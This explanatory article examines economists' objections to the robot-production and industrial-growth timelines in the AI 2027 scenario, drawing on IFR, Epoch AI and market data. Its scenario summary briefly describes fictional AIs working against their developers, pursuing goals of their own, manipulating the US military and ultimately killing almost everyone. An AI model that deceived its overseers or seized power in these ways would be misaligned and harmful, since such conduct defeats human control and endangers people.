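# Economists' objections to the speed of economic and industrial change in AI 2027

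## What AI 2027 says about robots, factories and special economic zones

*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, is a forecast written as a story. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025. The company's AI systems take over all of its research, improve themselves and, within about a year, become superintelligent, meaning much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The AI then starts rebuilding the physical economy. Car plants become robot factories, governments suspend their ordinary rules in special economic zones, and robot production reaches a million a month during 2028. Economists and other critics argue that this pace is too fast because technologies take years or decades to spread, factories need permits, parts and time, and the slowest tasks in an economy hold back the rest. Some of these critics are responding to *AI 2027* itself,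 and others are writing about fast AI-driven growth in general.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published the scenario on 3 April 2025. Its lead author was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. His co-authors were Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, founder of the Center for AI Policy; Romeo Dean, a computer science student at Harvard; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. None of the five is an economist. The story splits into two endings in late 2027, after OpenBrain's staff find signs that their newest model is working against them. In the "race" ending, a committee of executives and officials votes to carry on, the American and Chinese AIs both turn out to have goals of their own, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes to stop and rebuild the system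 in a form that people can check, and humans keep control. The authors first wrote the race ending, which seemed to them the most plausible course. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the scenario has an intelligence explosion in 2027 and then an industrial explosion in 2028.

Those years were not a firm prediction. In November 2025, AI Futures Project added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 was the authors' single most likely year for human-level AI and that their median dates were later. By August 2026, the group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) put real progress at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's speed.

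### The timetable in each ending

The slowdown ending gives the more complete timeline. By February 2028 OpenBrain has a model that outdoes top human experts at nearly every cognitive task, and the United States and China both announce special economic zones in which AIs can build up industry without the usual red tape. Robot design now moves at superhuman speed, but buying and assembling the equipment, and then making and shipping the robots, is still slow. AI 2027 estimates that because the United States builds about a million cars a month, a buyer who converted 10% of the car factories "might be able to make 100,000 robots per month". OpenBrain, by then worth $10 trillion, begins to do this, paying for the factories with a fraction of a percent of its shares. In the story, production is projected to reach a million units a month by mid-year.

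Superintelligence arrives only in April. By May the special economic zones are running, mostly as factories for robots and specialised industrial machinery, and growth is still exponential in October. AI 2027 never reports whether output reached the million.

The calculation assumes that a plant can make one robot for every car it used to make. At that rate, making a million robots a month would take the entire American car industry, so most of the projected output has to come from plants that nobody has yet built or converted, or from robots much simpler than a car. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede in a footnote that assembly lines have never been converted this fast. They argue that superintelligences could manage the work better, using video calls on workers' own phones to tell each person which piece to install where, while also talking to every supplier and tracking every part. As a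 precedent they cite Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who said that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest data centres in about a tenth of the normal time. They take Huang's remark "with a massive grain of salt" and add that they would otherwise have projected much faster growth. Even if Huang is right, his example is a single site that one buyer filled with equipment other firms had already made. It provides some evidence about coordination, but very little about how fast those firms could have made ten times as much equipment.

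In mid-2028 of the race ending, OpenBrain's superintelligence, Agent-5, persuades the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons. Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing, and both governments create networks of special economic zones to speed up their rearmament. According to the AI Futures Project, AI acts as central planner inside the zones, so a single system, rather than a market of separate firms, decides what the factories build and how. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs to AI come for the salaries, and Agent-5 coaches them through every detail of building the factories, using smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Some of the new capacity makes consumer goods and some makes weapons, but most is used to build more capacity. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million new robots a month.

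Robot production reaches a million a month, at least on paper, about half a year earlier in the ending where OpenBrain stops to rebuild its AI than in the ending where it races ahead. AI 2027 does not explain the difference. It is probably an accident of drafting, and a reason not to read too much into the exact figures.

AI 2027 also uses "robots" broadly. The million is a total across every new kind, including general-purpose humanoids, autonomous vehicles and specialised assembly-line equipment. Many of the machines cannot move about and, according to another footnote, would be better described as new machine tools. Others are drones and missiles. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoids, 570,000 robotic arms, 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots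 in 2025. Most of the wheeled robots were vacuum cleaners. A million a month is 12 million a year, which is about 750 times the 2025 output of humanoids and some 21 times that of robotic arms, but less than that of drones and far less than that of wheeled robots. The scenario does not break its total down by type, so nobody can say how hard the target is.

### How the robot economy feeds itself

American car factories switched to making planes and tanks during the Second World War, and in an appendix AI 2027 guesses that superintelligent managers could carry out such a conversion about five times as fast. The converted factories would mass-produce robots that are better and cheaper than existing ones. These robots would help build more efficient factories and laboratories, which would in turn produce more and better robots. This cycle would continue until what AI 2027 calls the robot economy,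 meaning everything the AIs direct across all the zones, is as large as the human one. After that, the robot economy would have to find its own raw materials and energy, but AI 2027 supposes that it would already have made huge numbers of mining robots and solar panels.

In the race ending of AI 2027, the robot economy in the special economic zones would double in about a year if it were truly autonomous, but it doubles faster because it can trade with the human economy. According to a footnote, this effect is largest at the start, when the robot economy depends on shipments from outside and still has plenty of existing equipment to cannibalise. Later, it needs more than the human economy could supply. This concession matters to the dispute with economists because it means that the fastest growth in the story, in 2028, depends on ordinary suppliers outside the zones, with ordinary lead times.

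Alexander gives his own view in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The zones seem to him a natural answer to an unusual situation, in which a few superintelligences exist alongside an otherwise unchanged economy. The AIs would get some land, such as a stretch of desert, and cover it with factories. He allows that the first stage would probably have to happen in existing car plants, with human workers in a normal city, perhaps Detroit, though a small zone might cover a few blocks of it. He is less comfortable with the speed. He writes that he is sceptical of very fast automation, but that his colleagues have researched the question carefully and he can object only from "vague heuristics".

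AI 2027 has less supporting research on industry than on other topics. Alexander lists five research supplements to the scenario, on computing power, timelines, the takeoff to superintelligence, AI goals and security, but none on industry. For the robot numbers he refers readers to an outside essay by Benjamin Todd, and the appendix recommends a few pages by the research group Forethought.

### Doubling times and growth rates

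The scenario measures industrial growth by doubling time, which is how long a quantity takes to double if it keeps growing at its current rate. For a yearly growth rate g, as a decimal, the doubling time T in years is

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

At 3.5% annual growth, output doubles in about 20 years, the figure AI 2027 uses for the modern world economy. A country that doubles its output in ten years, as China has done, is growing at about 7.2% a year. At 100% annual growth, output doubles in one year.

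Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that growth in their story speeds up by "about 1.5 orders of magnitude" within a few years. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 1.5 orders of magnitude is 10^1.5, or about 31.6. A growth rate of 3% multiplied by 31.6 is 95% a year, which nearly doubles the economy every year. That fits the one-year doubling time of the autonomous zones.

A footnote in AI 2027 gets a faster rate by dividing the doubling time instead of multiplying the percentage growth rate. A doubling time of 20 years becomes 2 years after one order of magnitude and 0.2 years after two. One and a half orders of magnitude gives 0.63 years, or about seven and a half months, which means the economy triples in a year. The two methods give different answers mostly because of compounding, since at such speeds machines built in January are building other machines by summer.

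| Growth per year | Doubling time | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | World economy, roughly |
| 25% | 3.1 years | Half-hearted automation, in Alexander's illustration |
| 50% | 1.7 years | Full automation, in the same illustration |
| 95% | 1.04 years | 3% growth times 31.6 |
| 199% | 0.63 years | 20-year doubling time divided by 31.6 |

Alexander gave his figures in a passing remark about why governments would not dare to delay, and he may not have meant them as estimates. Still, they are well below what the appendix implies.

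AI 2027 supports a doubling time of a year with comparisons rather than a model. The most concrete is a car factory, which it estimates produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. Tesla's plant in Shanghai has 4.5 million square feet of floor and makes 750,000 vehicles a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons in total. Nobody has published the plant's weight, so AI 2027 estimates it from the density of the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tons and has 2.77 million square feet of floor. At that density the plant would weigh around 590,000 tons, and a factory is presumably lighter per square foot than a skyscraper. The plant would therefore produce its own weight in cars in five months or less. From this, AI 2027 suggests that a fully robotic economy might reproduce itself in under a year, as long as it did not run short of raw materials.

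The arithmetic is sound, but it counts only the weight of the last factory in the supply chain. To double, a robot economy would also have to copy the steel mills, battery plants, parts makers and mines that supply the Shanghai factory. Car factories also don't build other car factories. The comparison does show that a one-year doubling breaks no obvious physical limit on how fast a plant can process material.

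The remaining comparisons are biological and much looser. Plants and insects often double in weeks, so perhaps sufficiently well-designed robots could too. Bacteria double in hours. AI 2027 suggests that the robot economy might eventually resemble a new kind of indigestible alga that doubles twice a day, about four orders of magnitude faster than today's economy, and covers the oceans in two months. Predator species would turn the algae into useful products, which floating factories would use. AI 2027 leaves the algae out of its story, and it compares the whole exercise to asking the inventors of the steam engine how long a modern car factory would take to produce its own weight in cars.

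Yet the later chapters of the race ending seem to draw on the faster end of the range. A robot economy that makes a million robots a month at the end of 2028 would make a little over two million a month in early 2030 if output doubled every year, and three or four million if it tripled. But in the story, the robot economy fills the old zones, the new zones and large parts of the ocean by early 2030. Either the machines have become enormous or growth has sped up well beyond both readings of the 1.5 orders of magnitude.

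*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 successor to *AI 2027*, still includes growth of this kind. It recommends a policy rather than predicting one, and in its plan governments deliberately hold back superintelligence until 2040. Even with that delay, the plan involves "economic growth roughly doubling every year", according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo.

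### Arrival, adoption and construction

Critics of AI 2027 often argue at once about when superintelligence will arrive, how fast existing firms will adopt it, and how fast anyone can build new physical capacity. Each question needs different evidence. A survey of how many companies use chatbots is evidence about adoption, but it is little help in estimating how long it takes to pour a factory's foundations. Lead times for gearboxes help in estimating the speed of construction, but not the date of superintelligence.

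Alexander draws part of this distinction in Astral Codex Ten. He writes that sceptics expect limits on AI progress, such as scarce computing power, and limits on automation, such as regulations and the time it takes to build factories. On their view, the two together mean that AI gets a little smarter, automates a little more of the economy, uses that to get smarter still, and takes off gradually over decades. *AI 2027* challenges the limits on AI progress. Its AIs improve inside data centres by making better use of the computers they already have, and they reach superintelligence while the world outside is much as it was. They meet the limits on automation only after that. The scenario uses the zones to get past these limits, since a new factory under AI direction does not have to wait for an old firm to reorganise.

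Denain and Rivière separate the questions differently. They assume that capable robots exist, that demand for them is practically unlimited, and that ordinary human engineers and managers remain in charge, then ask how fast factories and parts could follow. This isolates construction almost completely, but it leaves out the superintelligent management on which *AI 2027* relies. One could fairly object that their estimate is therefore a lower bound on the speed.

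Even if superintelligence arrives when the scenario says it will, there are roughly three camps on how adoption and construction would follow. One, whose best-known members are the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expects economic and social effects to be slow, "on the timescale of decades", as quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*. Another expects explosive growth, but later than 2028 or by a route other than applying superintelligence to car plants. The third, the AI 2027 team, expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the resulting systems will make the sceptics' calculations about what AI cannot do irrelevant.

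Narayanan and Kapoor would not readily accept the supposition that superintelligence arrives in 2028. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen of *AI 2027* published in Asterisk in November 2025, they treat "strong AGI", a system that can do virtually everything people can, as a property of the AI and its surroundings together. A laboratory could not produce it alone, because it would have to develop through long contact with the real world, at the pace the world allows. When strong AGI arrives is therefore, for them, very nearly the same question as when it is adopted. They also agree that if such a system were in use within the next decade, their own framework would have failed. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen concede in return that AI will spread through the economy fairly gradually before strong AGI. So anyone who grants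 superintelligence in 2028 but still doubts a million robots a month needs an argument that holds even if a superintelligence is managing production. Such an argument might be found mainly in the building of factories and the supply of parts.

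## Robot production from 2024 to 2026

The gap between a million robots a month and current world production depends on which machines count as robots. The best statistics cover industrial robots, the programmable arms and similar machines that weld, lift and assemble in factories. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, counts them every year. Factories installed 542,000 worldwide in 2024, according to IFR's *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025). They installed more than 600,000 in 2025, up 11%, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026).

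| Country | Installed in 2024 | Installed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 295,000 | 354,000 |
| United States | 34,200 | 38,500 |
| Japan | 44,500 | 36,200 |
| South Korea | 30,600 | 30,000 |
| Germany | 27,000 | under 25,000 |
| India | 9,100 | 10,500 |
| Italy | 8,800 | 7,800 |
| Mexico | 5,600 | under 5,200 |
| France | 4,900 | 4,500 |
| Spain | 5,100 | 4,300 |
| Canada | 3,800 | 4,000 |
| World | 542,000 | over 600,000 |

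China installed more industrial robots in 2025 than the rest of the world combined. It also has the most in use. China Daily (2025) put the number at 2,027,000 in 2024, out of 4,664,000 worldwide, compared with 450,500 in Japan. China's total had doubled in three years, which is fast for a machine that factories already buy in the hundreds of thousands. The number in use worldwide grew by 9% in 2025, to about 5 million.

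AI 2027's robot boom begins in American car plants, but on these figures the United States is a weak place to start. It has many firms that fit robots into production lines but few that make them, and it imports most of its robots from Japan and Europe. The scenario's opening figure of 100,000 robots a month, or 1.2 million a year, is twice the number installed worldwide in 2025 and about 31 times the number installed in American factories. Chinese makers supplied 195,000 industrial robots to their home market alone that year.

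The IFR expects growth to stay steady. Installations in 2025 were about 5% above the 575,000 it had forecast. It now forecasts 655,000 for 2026 and 806,000 for 2029, or growth of a little under 8% a year. At that rate, installations would take more than nine years to double. Sales of professional service robots, which businesses use for jobs other than manufacturing, are growing faster. IFR's *Press Releases* (2026) report that these sales rose 24% in 2025 to almost 250,000, including 117,000 robots for transport and logistics.

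According to the same releases, the world's factories have 152 industrial robots for every 10,000 employees, while South Korea's have 1,066, so there might be work for many more. Bringing the whole world up to the Korean level would take roughly 30 million more robots, or two and a half years' output at a million a month.

### Humanoid shipments by maker

Humanoid robots, which are shaped roughly like people and could in principle work wherever people do, hardly existed as a product before 2025. The market research firm IDC estimated that makers shipped about 18,000 in 2025, up 508% in a year (CGTN, 2026), which implies about 3,000 in 2024. Other firms counted fewer for 2025. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 16,000, and Ngo's *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (2026)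 gives roughly 13,000, a figure from the research firm Omdia.

The estimates for the first half of 2026 are just as far apart. Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 humanoid robot shipments, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted over 22,000, and IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). A Chinese trade alliance claims that Chinese firms alone shipped more than 30,000, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). The three research firms all found rapid growth, with shipments between 3.7 and 5.3 times those of a year earlier. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports Counterpoint's third-quarter count of more than 16,000, which brought the total for the first nine months to over 38,000.

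| Maker | Shipped in 2025 | Shipped in first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot (China) | about 5,200 | 8,400 to 9,700 |
| Unitree (China) | 4,300 to over 5,500 | 5,900 to over 7,000 |
| UBTech (China) | about 800 | about 1,000 |
| Leju (China) | about 800 | 650 |
| Tesla (US) | under 800 | undisclosed |
| All makers | 13,000 to over 18,000 | 19,100 to nearly 25,000 |

Several entries for 2025 come from multiplying Counterpoint's market shares by its total, so they are approximate. Galbot, another Chinese firm, shipped more than 1,100 humanoids in the first half of 2026, which put it third behind AgiBot and Unitree.

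Some of the disagreement is about what to count. Unitree said in a clarification that it had delivered more than 5,500 humanoids to customers in 2025, had built more than 6,500, and had orders for more than it delivered. These figures exclude its two-armed robots on wheels, which other firms may count as humanoids. Unitree's own numbers are also slightly inconsistent. It sold 5 humanoids in 2023 and 410 in 2024, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone*. Adding the 2025 deliveries gives at least 5,915, but China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) reports that the share prospectus total for the three years is 5,632. Perhaps the prospectus leaves out robots that customers had received but not yet accepted or paid for. The discrepancy is small compared with Unitree's more than tenfold growth from 2024 to 2025.

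American makers account for a very small share of the robots in these counts. Counterpoint put Tesla's share of the 2025 market at nearly 5%, or just under 800 robots, while Omdia estimated in Fortune (2026) that Tesla and Figure AI had each shipped a few hundred or fewer. Smart Analytics Global attributes more than 97% of shipments in the first half of 2026 to Chinese vendors. If that is right, all non-Chinese vendors together shipped fewer than 600 humanoids in those six months.

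### Prices

Unitree's average humanoid sold for 593,400 yuan (about $85,000) in 2023 and 167,600 yuan (about $25,000) in 2025, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026). The average fell partly because the full-size H1 was Unitree's only humanoid in 2023, and the company has since added two smaller models, the medium-sized G1 and the compact R1. But its gross margin rose to nearly 60% over the same period, so costs must have fallen too, and Unitree could cut prices further.

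The average price across the industry is about the same. IDC put humanoid revenue for 2025 at about $440 million, or some $24,000 a robot. Smart Analytics Global expects nearly 60,000 shipments and $1.6 billion of revenue in 2026, or about $27,000 a robot. The cheapest models cost far less. Noetix, a Chinese firm, sells one called Bumi for under $1,600, though Counterpoint describes such robots as built for interaction and movement, with little capacity for structured work. Industrial robots are no cheaper than humanoids on average. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) values a year's installations at $16.7 billion, or about $31,000 a machine if that figure covers the 542,000 installed in 2024.

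Buying 12 million robots a year at $25,000 each would cost $300 billion. OpenBrain, valued at $10 trillion, could afford that. Critics therefore have little reason to object to the price of robots, unless a rush of orders makes scarce parts more expensive.

### Announced capacity and actual output

The largest gap between plans and output is at Tesla. On 21 October 2026 the company announced that it had started producing its humanoid robot, Optimus, at its plant in Fremont, California. According to 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, Tesla designed the line to make a million robots a year and plans another in Texas that would eventually make 10 million. Twelve such Fremont lines could make the million robots a month in AI 2027. But Tesla disclosed no output, orders or revenue for Optimus. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said production would increase very slowly and would take at least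 a year to reach the line's full design rate of 20,000 robots a week.

Tesla also wants the first 10,000 to 20,000 robots for itself, so they can practise tasks and generate training data. Other companies will have to wait until around the end of 2027. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) calls this a delay and attributes it to problems with the robot's hands, durability and AI. Lambert adds that the Chinese carmaker XPeng and the American robot maker Boston Dynamics face the same problems.

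The Fremont line is also the closest real case so far to the conversions in AI 2027. Musk announced early in 2026 that Tesla would phase out its Model S and Model X cars, and within the year the company had a robot line running where it had made them. This lends some support to the idea that car plants can change over quickly, but much less to the assumption that they will soon make one robot for every car. Musk says output depends on whichever of Optimus's roughly 10,000 parts is hardest to get.

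Agility, another American maker, set a target of 10,000 humanoids a year for its RoboFab factory. Denain and Rivière estimate that the factory makes between 150 and 500 a year, or at most 5% of the target.

Chinese makers have done better against their plans. UBTech began 2026 expecting to ship 2,000 to 3,000 Walker S robots and has since raised that figure to 5,000, although it delivered only about 1,000 humanoids of all kinds in the first half. According to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), AgiBot had produced 20,000 robots in total by September, up from a little over 5,000 at the start of the year. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was close to 2 billion yuan, nearly double its revenue for all of 2025.

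Forecasters have tended to underestimate the Chinese market. Morgan Stanley expected it to buy around 28,000 humanoids in 2026. Chinese customers accounted for more than 85% of world demand in the first half of the year, and if that share held, they had bought about 32,000 by the end of September. Longer-term forecasts are far below what AI 2027 describes. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) predicts just over 510,000 shipments for 2030. That would be a 28-fold increase in five years, but AI 2027's rate of a million robots a month would be more than 23 times higher. IDC was not trying to forecast a world with superintelligence, so its figure shows only what the industry would do without it.

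### What the robots can do at work

Few humanoids do industrial work. According to IDC, more than 85% went to performances, education, data collection and guided tours in 2025. Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of 2026 shows some movement towards industry. Entertainment, performance, research and data production still took more than 60% of shipments, and service and guidance about 19%, while manufacturing took 13% and warehousing and logistics 5%. That means about 4,000 of the 22,000 robots Counterpoint counted went to factories and warehouses.

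The mix of customers varies widely between makers. Research and education bring in 73.6% of Unitree's humanoid revenue, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public*. Jiemian's *Unitree says 2025 humanoid robot shipments topped 5,500, beating forecasts* reports that the company had sold none of its humanoids to industry. UBTech's customers are mainly car and electronics makers. AgiBot has placed groups of its G2 robots on lines that produce consumer electronics and car components, and Galbot announced successful tests on the battery maker CATL's production lines.

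The tasks are simple ones, such as moving materials, sorting and inspection. Shipment figures also don't measure how many of these robots do work that a company would otherwise pay a person to do, because many industrial deployments are still pilots. AgiBot's smaller models are often rented out to dance at places like shopping centres, which earns money but does not help build a robot economy.

Industrial use has also grown more slowly than Counterpoint's earlier forecast would require. In January 2026 the firm predicted that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would take 72% of humanoids in 2027. By mid-2026 manufacturing and logistics together took 18%. According to DIGITIMES, the extra robots in the third quarter went mainly to shops, theme parks and other public places.

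Hands are now harder to develop for humanoid robots than the ability to move around. More than 100 teams entered robots in the 2026 Beijing humanoid half marathon, 38% of them with fully autonomous navigation, and some of the robots ran faster than people. Tesla's executives say they have mostly settled the design of Optimus apart from its hands, but are still working on the hand's gears, structure and long-term reliability.

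Denain and Rivière think limited dexterity may matter less than it seems, since warehouse work and light manufacturing don't need full dexterity, and the robotics company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers. Better software might therefore make existing hardware useful quite suddenly, which is close to what AI 2027 assumes. Demand for robots would then change much faster than supply. Better software would not by itself stop a finger joint from wearing out after a few months of factory shifts, and engineers usually discover this kind of wear by running a joint for that long.

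### A million a month against current output

Denain and Rivière also estimate how fast output of each type of robot has been growing. They write about robots in general, not about AI 2027. The last column below shows 12 million (a year's output at a million a month) divided by each 2025 figure.

| Type | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 trend | 12 million as a multiple of 2025 output |
|---|---|---|---|
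| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 750 |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 10 months | 148 |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months | 21 |
| Humanoids, quadrupeds and arms | 667,000 | | 18 |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 0.75 |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 42 months | 0.36 |
| All five | 49.7 million | | 0.24 |

Humanoids have the shortest doubling time, and it is the one Denain and Rivière trust least. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from half a million to a million. Most buyers also want humanoids for research or marketing, and that demand could run out long before output reached the millions. If the trend continued, it would lead to about 75 million humanoids in 2031, which they consider much more speculative than their other projections. They don't dismiss it altogether, because humanoid production is growing faster than that of many products did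 at the same stage, and makers have so far invested little in automated production lines, so there may be easy gains left.

Denain and Rivière consider the trend for quadrupeds, or robot dogs, more reliable, because buyers use them for inspection, security and surveillance. Chinese makers have cut prices by more than 90% relative to Boston Dynamics, and an entry-level model now costs about $1,600. Their estimate of 81,000 quadrupeds for 2025 may be too high. They give Unitree about 40% of the market, which would be some 32,000 quadrupeds that year, but Unitree's prospectus reports 33,294 for 2023, 2024 and 2025 combined. Either Unitree's share was smaller in 2025 or the world made fewer robot dogs than they estimate. This has little effect on the combined figure for humanoids, quadrupeds and arms, since most of those machines are arms.

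The strength of the objection depends far more on how "robot" is defined than on any of these errors. Under the broadest definition, the world already makes about four times as many robots as AI 2027 has its economic zones producing at the end of 2028, and the objection disappears. But most of those robots are vacuum cleaners and drones, which cannot build a factory. Counting only humanoids makes the objection look overwhelming, which isn't quite fair either, because the million robots in AI 2027 include many other machines.

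In the scenario, most robots must produce more industrial capacity, so the most useful comparison is probably with today's factory machines. For industrial arms, the multiple is about 20, using the IFR's more recent count. That increase is a serious problem for an industry that takes eight or nine years to double, but a much smaller one than a multiple of 750 suggests. However, an industrial arm is bolted to the floor and repeats whatever task an engineer has set up. A million arms a month would not give the AIs a million general-purpose workers, and if the robot economy needs those, the relevant multiple is closer to the one for humanoids.

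That multiple is falling quickly. Counterpoint's figure for the third quarter of 2026 is equivalent to 64,000 humanoids a year, and 12 million is about 190 times that. Denain and Rivière assume that growth will slow to a doubling every nine months and project about 200,000 a year at the end of 2027, just before the robot boom in AI 2027 begins. The multiple would then be 60, and output would have to double about every two months to reach a million a month by the end of 2028. Their projection may be too low, since shipments have so far doubled about every seven months. At that rate, output at the end of 2027 would be a little over 300,000 a year and the multiple just under 40. Denain and Rivière also project 500,000 quadrupeds a year by then, and their trend for arms implies about 700,000. If these are counted along with the 200,000 humanoids, AI 2027's target would be between eight and nine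 times the industry's output at the start of 2028, or about three doublings away.

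## Engineering estimates of how fast robot output could rise

Making a million robots a month would require building or converting factories and then finding enough parts to supply them. Denain and Rivière estimate how long each would take. They suppose that demand for robots jumps at the end of 2027, that ordinary people still manage everything, and that robots are not yet helping to build more robots. Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, and Rivière, a professional forecaster, do not write as economists. Their work is not wholly independent of AI 2027, since they thank Kokotajlo for feedback and credit his co-author Romeo Dean with ideas behind the section on components.

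One analysis starts with how much earlier demand shocks, mostly wars, sped up production. If robots followed the same pattern, output would rise from the 200,000 humanoids a year it projects for the end of 2027 to between 10 and 30 million a year by the end of 2030. Its second estimate, based on what manufacturers would have to build and buy, is lower.

### Building and refitting factories

Denain and Rivière think that with unlimited funding, a new robot factory could be built in China in 6 to 9 months, compared with the more usual 10 to 12. Their main example is Tesla's car plant in Shanghai, which went from groundbreaking to trial production in 8 months. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more, so it makes more sense there to refit an existing car plant, which they estimate would take 6 to 10 months. They cite Ford's 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville, Kentucky,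 where the conversion from petrol to electric models was scheduled to take 8 to 10 months. Ford stopped making the old models there only in December 2025, so the conversion was not yet complete when the estimate came out in April 2026.

Tesla's robot line in Fremont is a better test. Tesla ended production of the Model S and Model X there in early May 2026 and removed the old assembly line in 46 days, according to Noqta's *Tesla Tears Down Its Model S/X Line in 46 Days* (2026). Tesla planned to convert the line in four months, which Electrek called "genuinely ambitious". It announced the start of production on the new line in October, about five and a half months after the last car. That is slightly faster than Denain and Rivière's range.

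*Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that most of the line was in place by October, but that reaching full output will take at least another year. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that Tesla went from a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter to several hundred in August. Managers were aiming for more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year. For comparison, a million robots a month is about 230,000 a week.

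New Western plants may go up faster than Denain and Rivière assume. *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Tesla began building a second Optimus factory in Texas at the end of March 2026 and that most of the steel frame was standing by September. Digital Today, a Korean news site, reports that production should start around summer 2027. If Tesla keeps to that schedule, the plant will have gone from the start of construction to production in about 15 months.

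The slowdown ending of AI 2027 allows four or five months between the first purchase of a car plant and production of a million robots a month. Going by Fremont, human managers could strip out a car line in that time and be close to making their first robots. The race ending allows about six months, just long enough for the quickest refitted plants to open. If superintelligent managers worked five times as fast, as AI 2027 guesses, a refit of 6 to 10 months would take five to nine weeks. Building times therefore rule out the scenario only if the work proceeds at human speed.

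### Floor space and workers

To estimate how much factory a million robots a month would need, Denain and Rivière start from Agility's RoboFab, which has 70,000 square feet and a target of 10,000 humanoids a year. They assume the real capacity is 60% of the target, or 6,000 a year, which comes to roughly 0.09 humanoids per square foot. Car factories manage about 0.1 vehicles. Twelve million humanoids a year would then need

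12,000,000 / 0.09 ≈ 133 million square feet

of floor, or a little under five square miles.

Denain and Rivière do the same calculation for 10 million humanoids, get 110 million square feet, and compare this with 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. That would make the Texas plant about 5.5 million square feet, but Tesla says it has more than 10 million. Using Tesla's figure, 10 million robots would need about 11 factories of that size, and AI 2027's 12 million would need about 13. Tesla's Shanghai plant has 4.5 million square feet, so 12 million robots would need about 30 factories of that size.

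Output per square foot also varies a great deal between plants. Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) lists a capacity of more than 950,000 cars a year for the Shanghai plant, or 0.21 per square foot, and about 375,000 for the Texas plant, or less than 0.04, on a site that also makes batteries. Making 12 million robots a year would take 57 million square feet at Shanghai's density and 320 million at Texas's. For robots, Tesla plans 5.2 million square feet of extra space in Texas and an eventual output of 10 million a year, according to Particle.news' *Tesla Sets Late-Summer Start for Optimus Production at Fremont*. That would be about 21 times the density Denain and Rivière assume. RoboFab's present output per square foot is between 2% and 8% of the density they assume. With a range this wide, floor area is little help in estimating how fast output could grow, though it shows there is plenty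 of room for growth.

Denain and Rivière think 40,000 people could build the factories for 10 million humanoid robots a year, and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. The estimate for running them may be much too low. The planned workforce at the RoboFab factory is 500 people, and with the same number of workers per square foot, 110 million square feet of factory space would need almost 800,000. Larger plants should need fewer people per square foot, but even the higher number would be available in AI 2027, where the special economic zones attract plenty of displaced workers.

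### Reducers and other parts

The parts are a harder problem. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, so robots use reducers, which are precision gearboxes between the motor and the joint. A reducer lowers speed to increase turning force, so a small motor can lift a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière count 20 to 40 reducers in a typical humanoid, of three main types. Planetary reducers carry the load in joints such as the thighs, cycloidal reducers are common in elbows, and strain wave reducers fit into tight spaces such as wrists and fingers.

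The world makes about 3 million suitable planetary reducers and 2 million cycloidal ones a year. The calculation assumes a fairly basic humanoid without very dexterous hands, which uses six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The current supply of each type is therefore enough for 500,000 humanoids a year. The table shows the limits for other parts and how much supply would have to increase to build 12 million humanoids.

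| Part | Humanoids a year from current supply | Increase needed for 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 24 times |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 24 times |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 | 12 times |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 | 10 times |
| High-resolution encoders | 1,250,000 | 10 times |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 | 8 times |
| Lead screws and ball screws | 2,500,000 | 5 times |
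| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 | 3 times |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 | 3 times |

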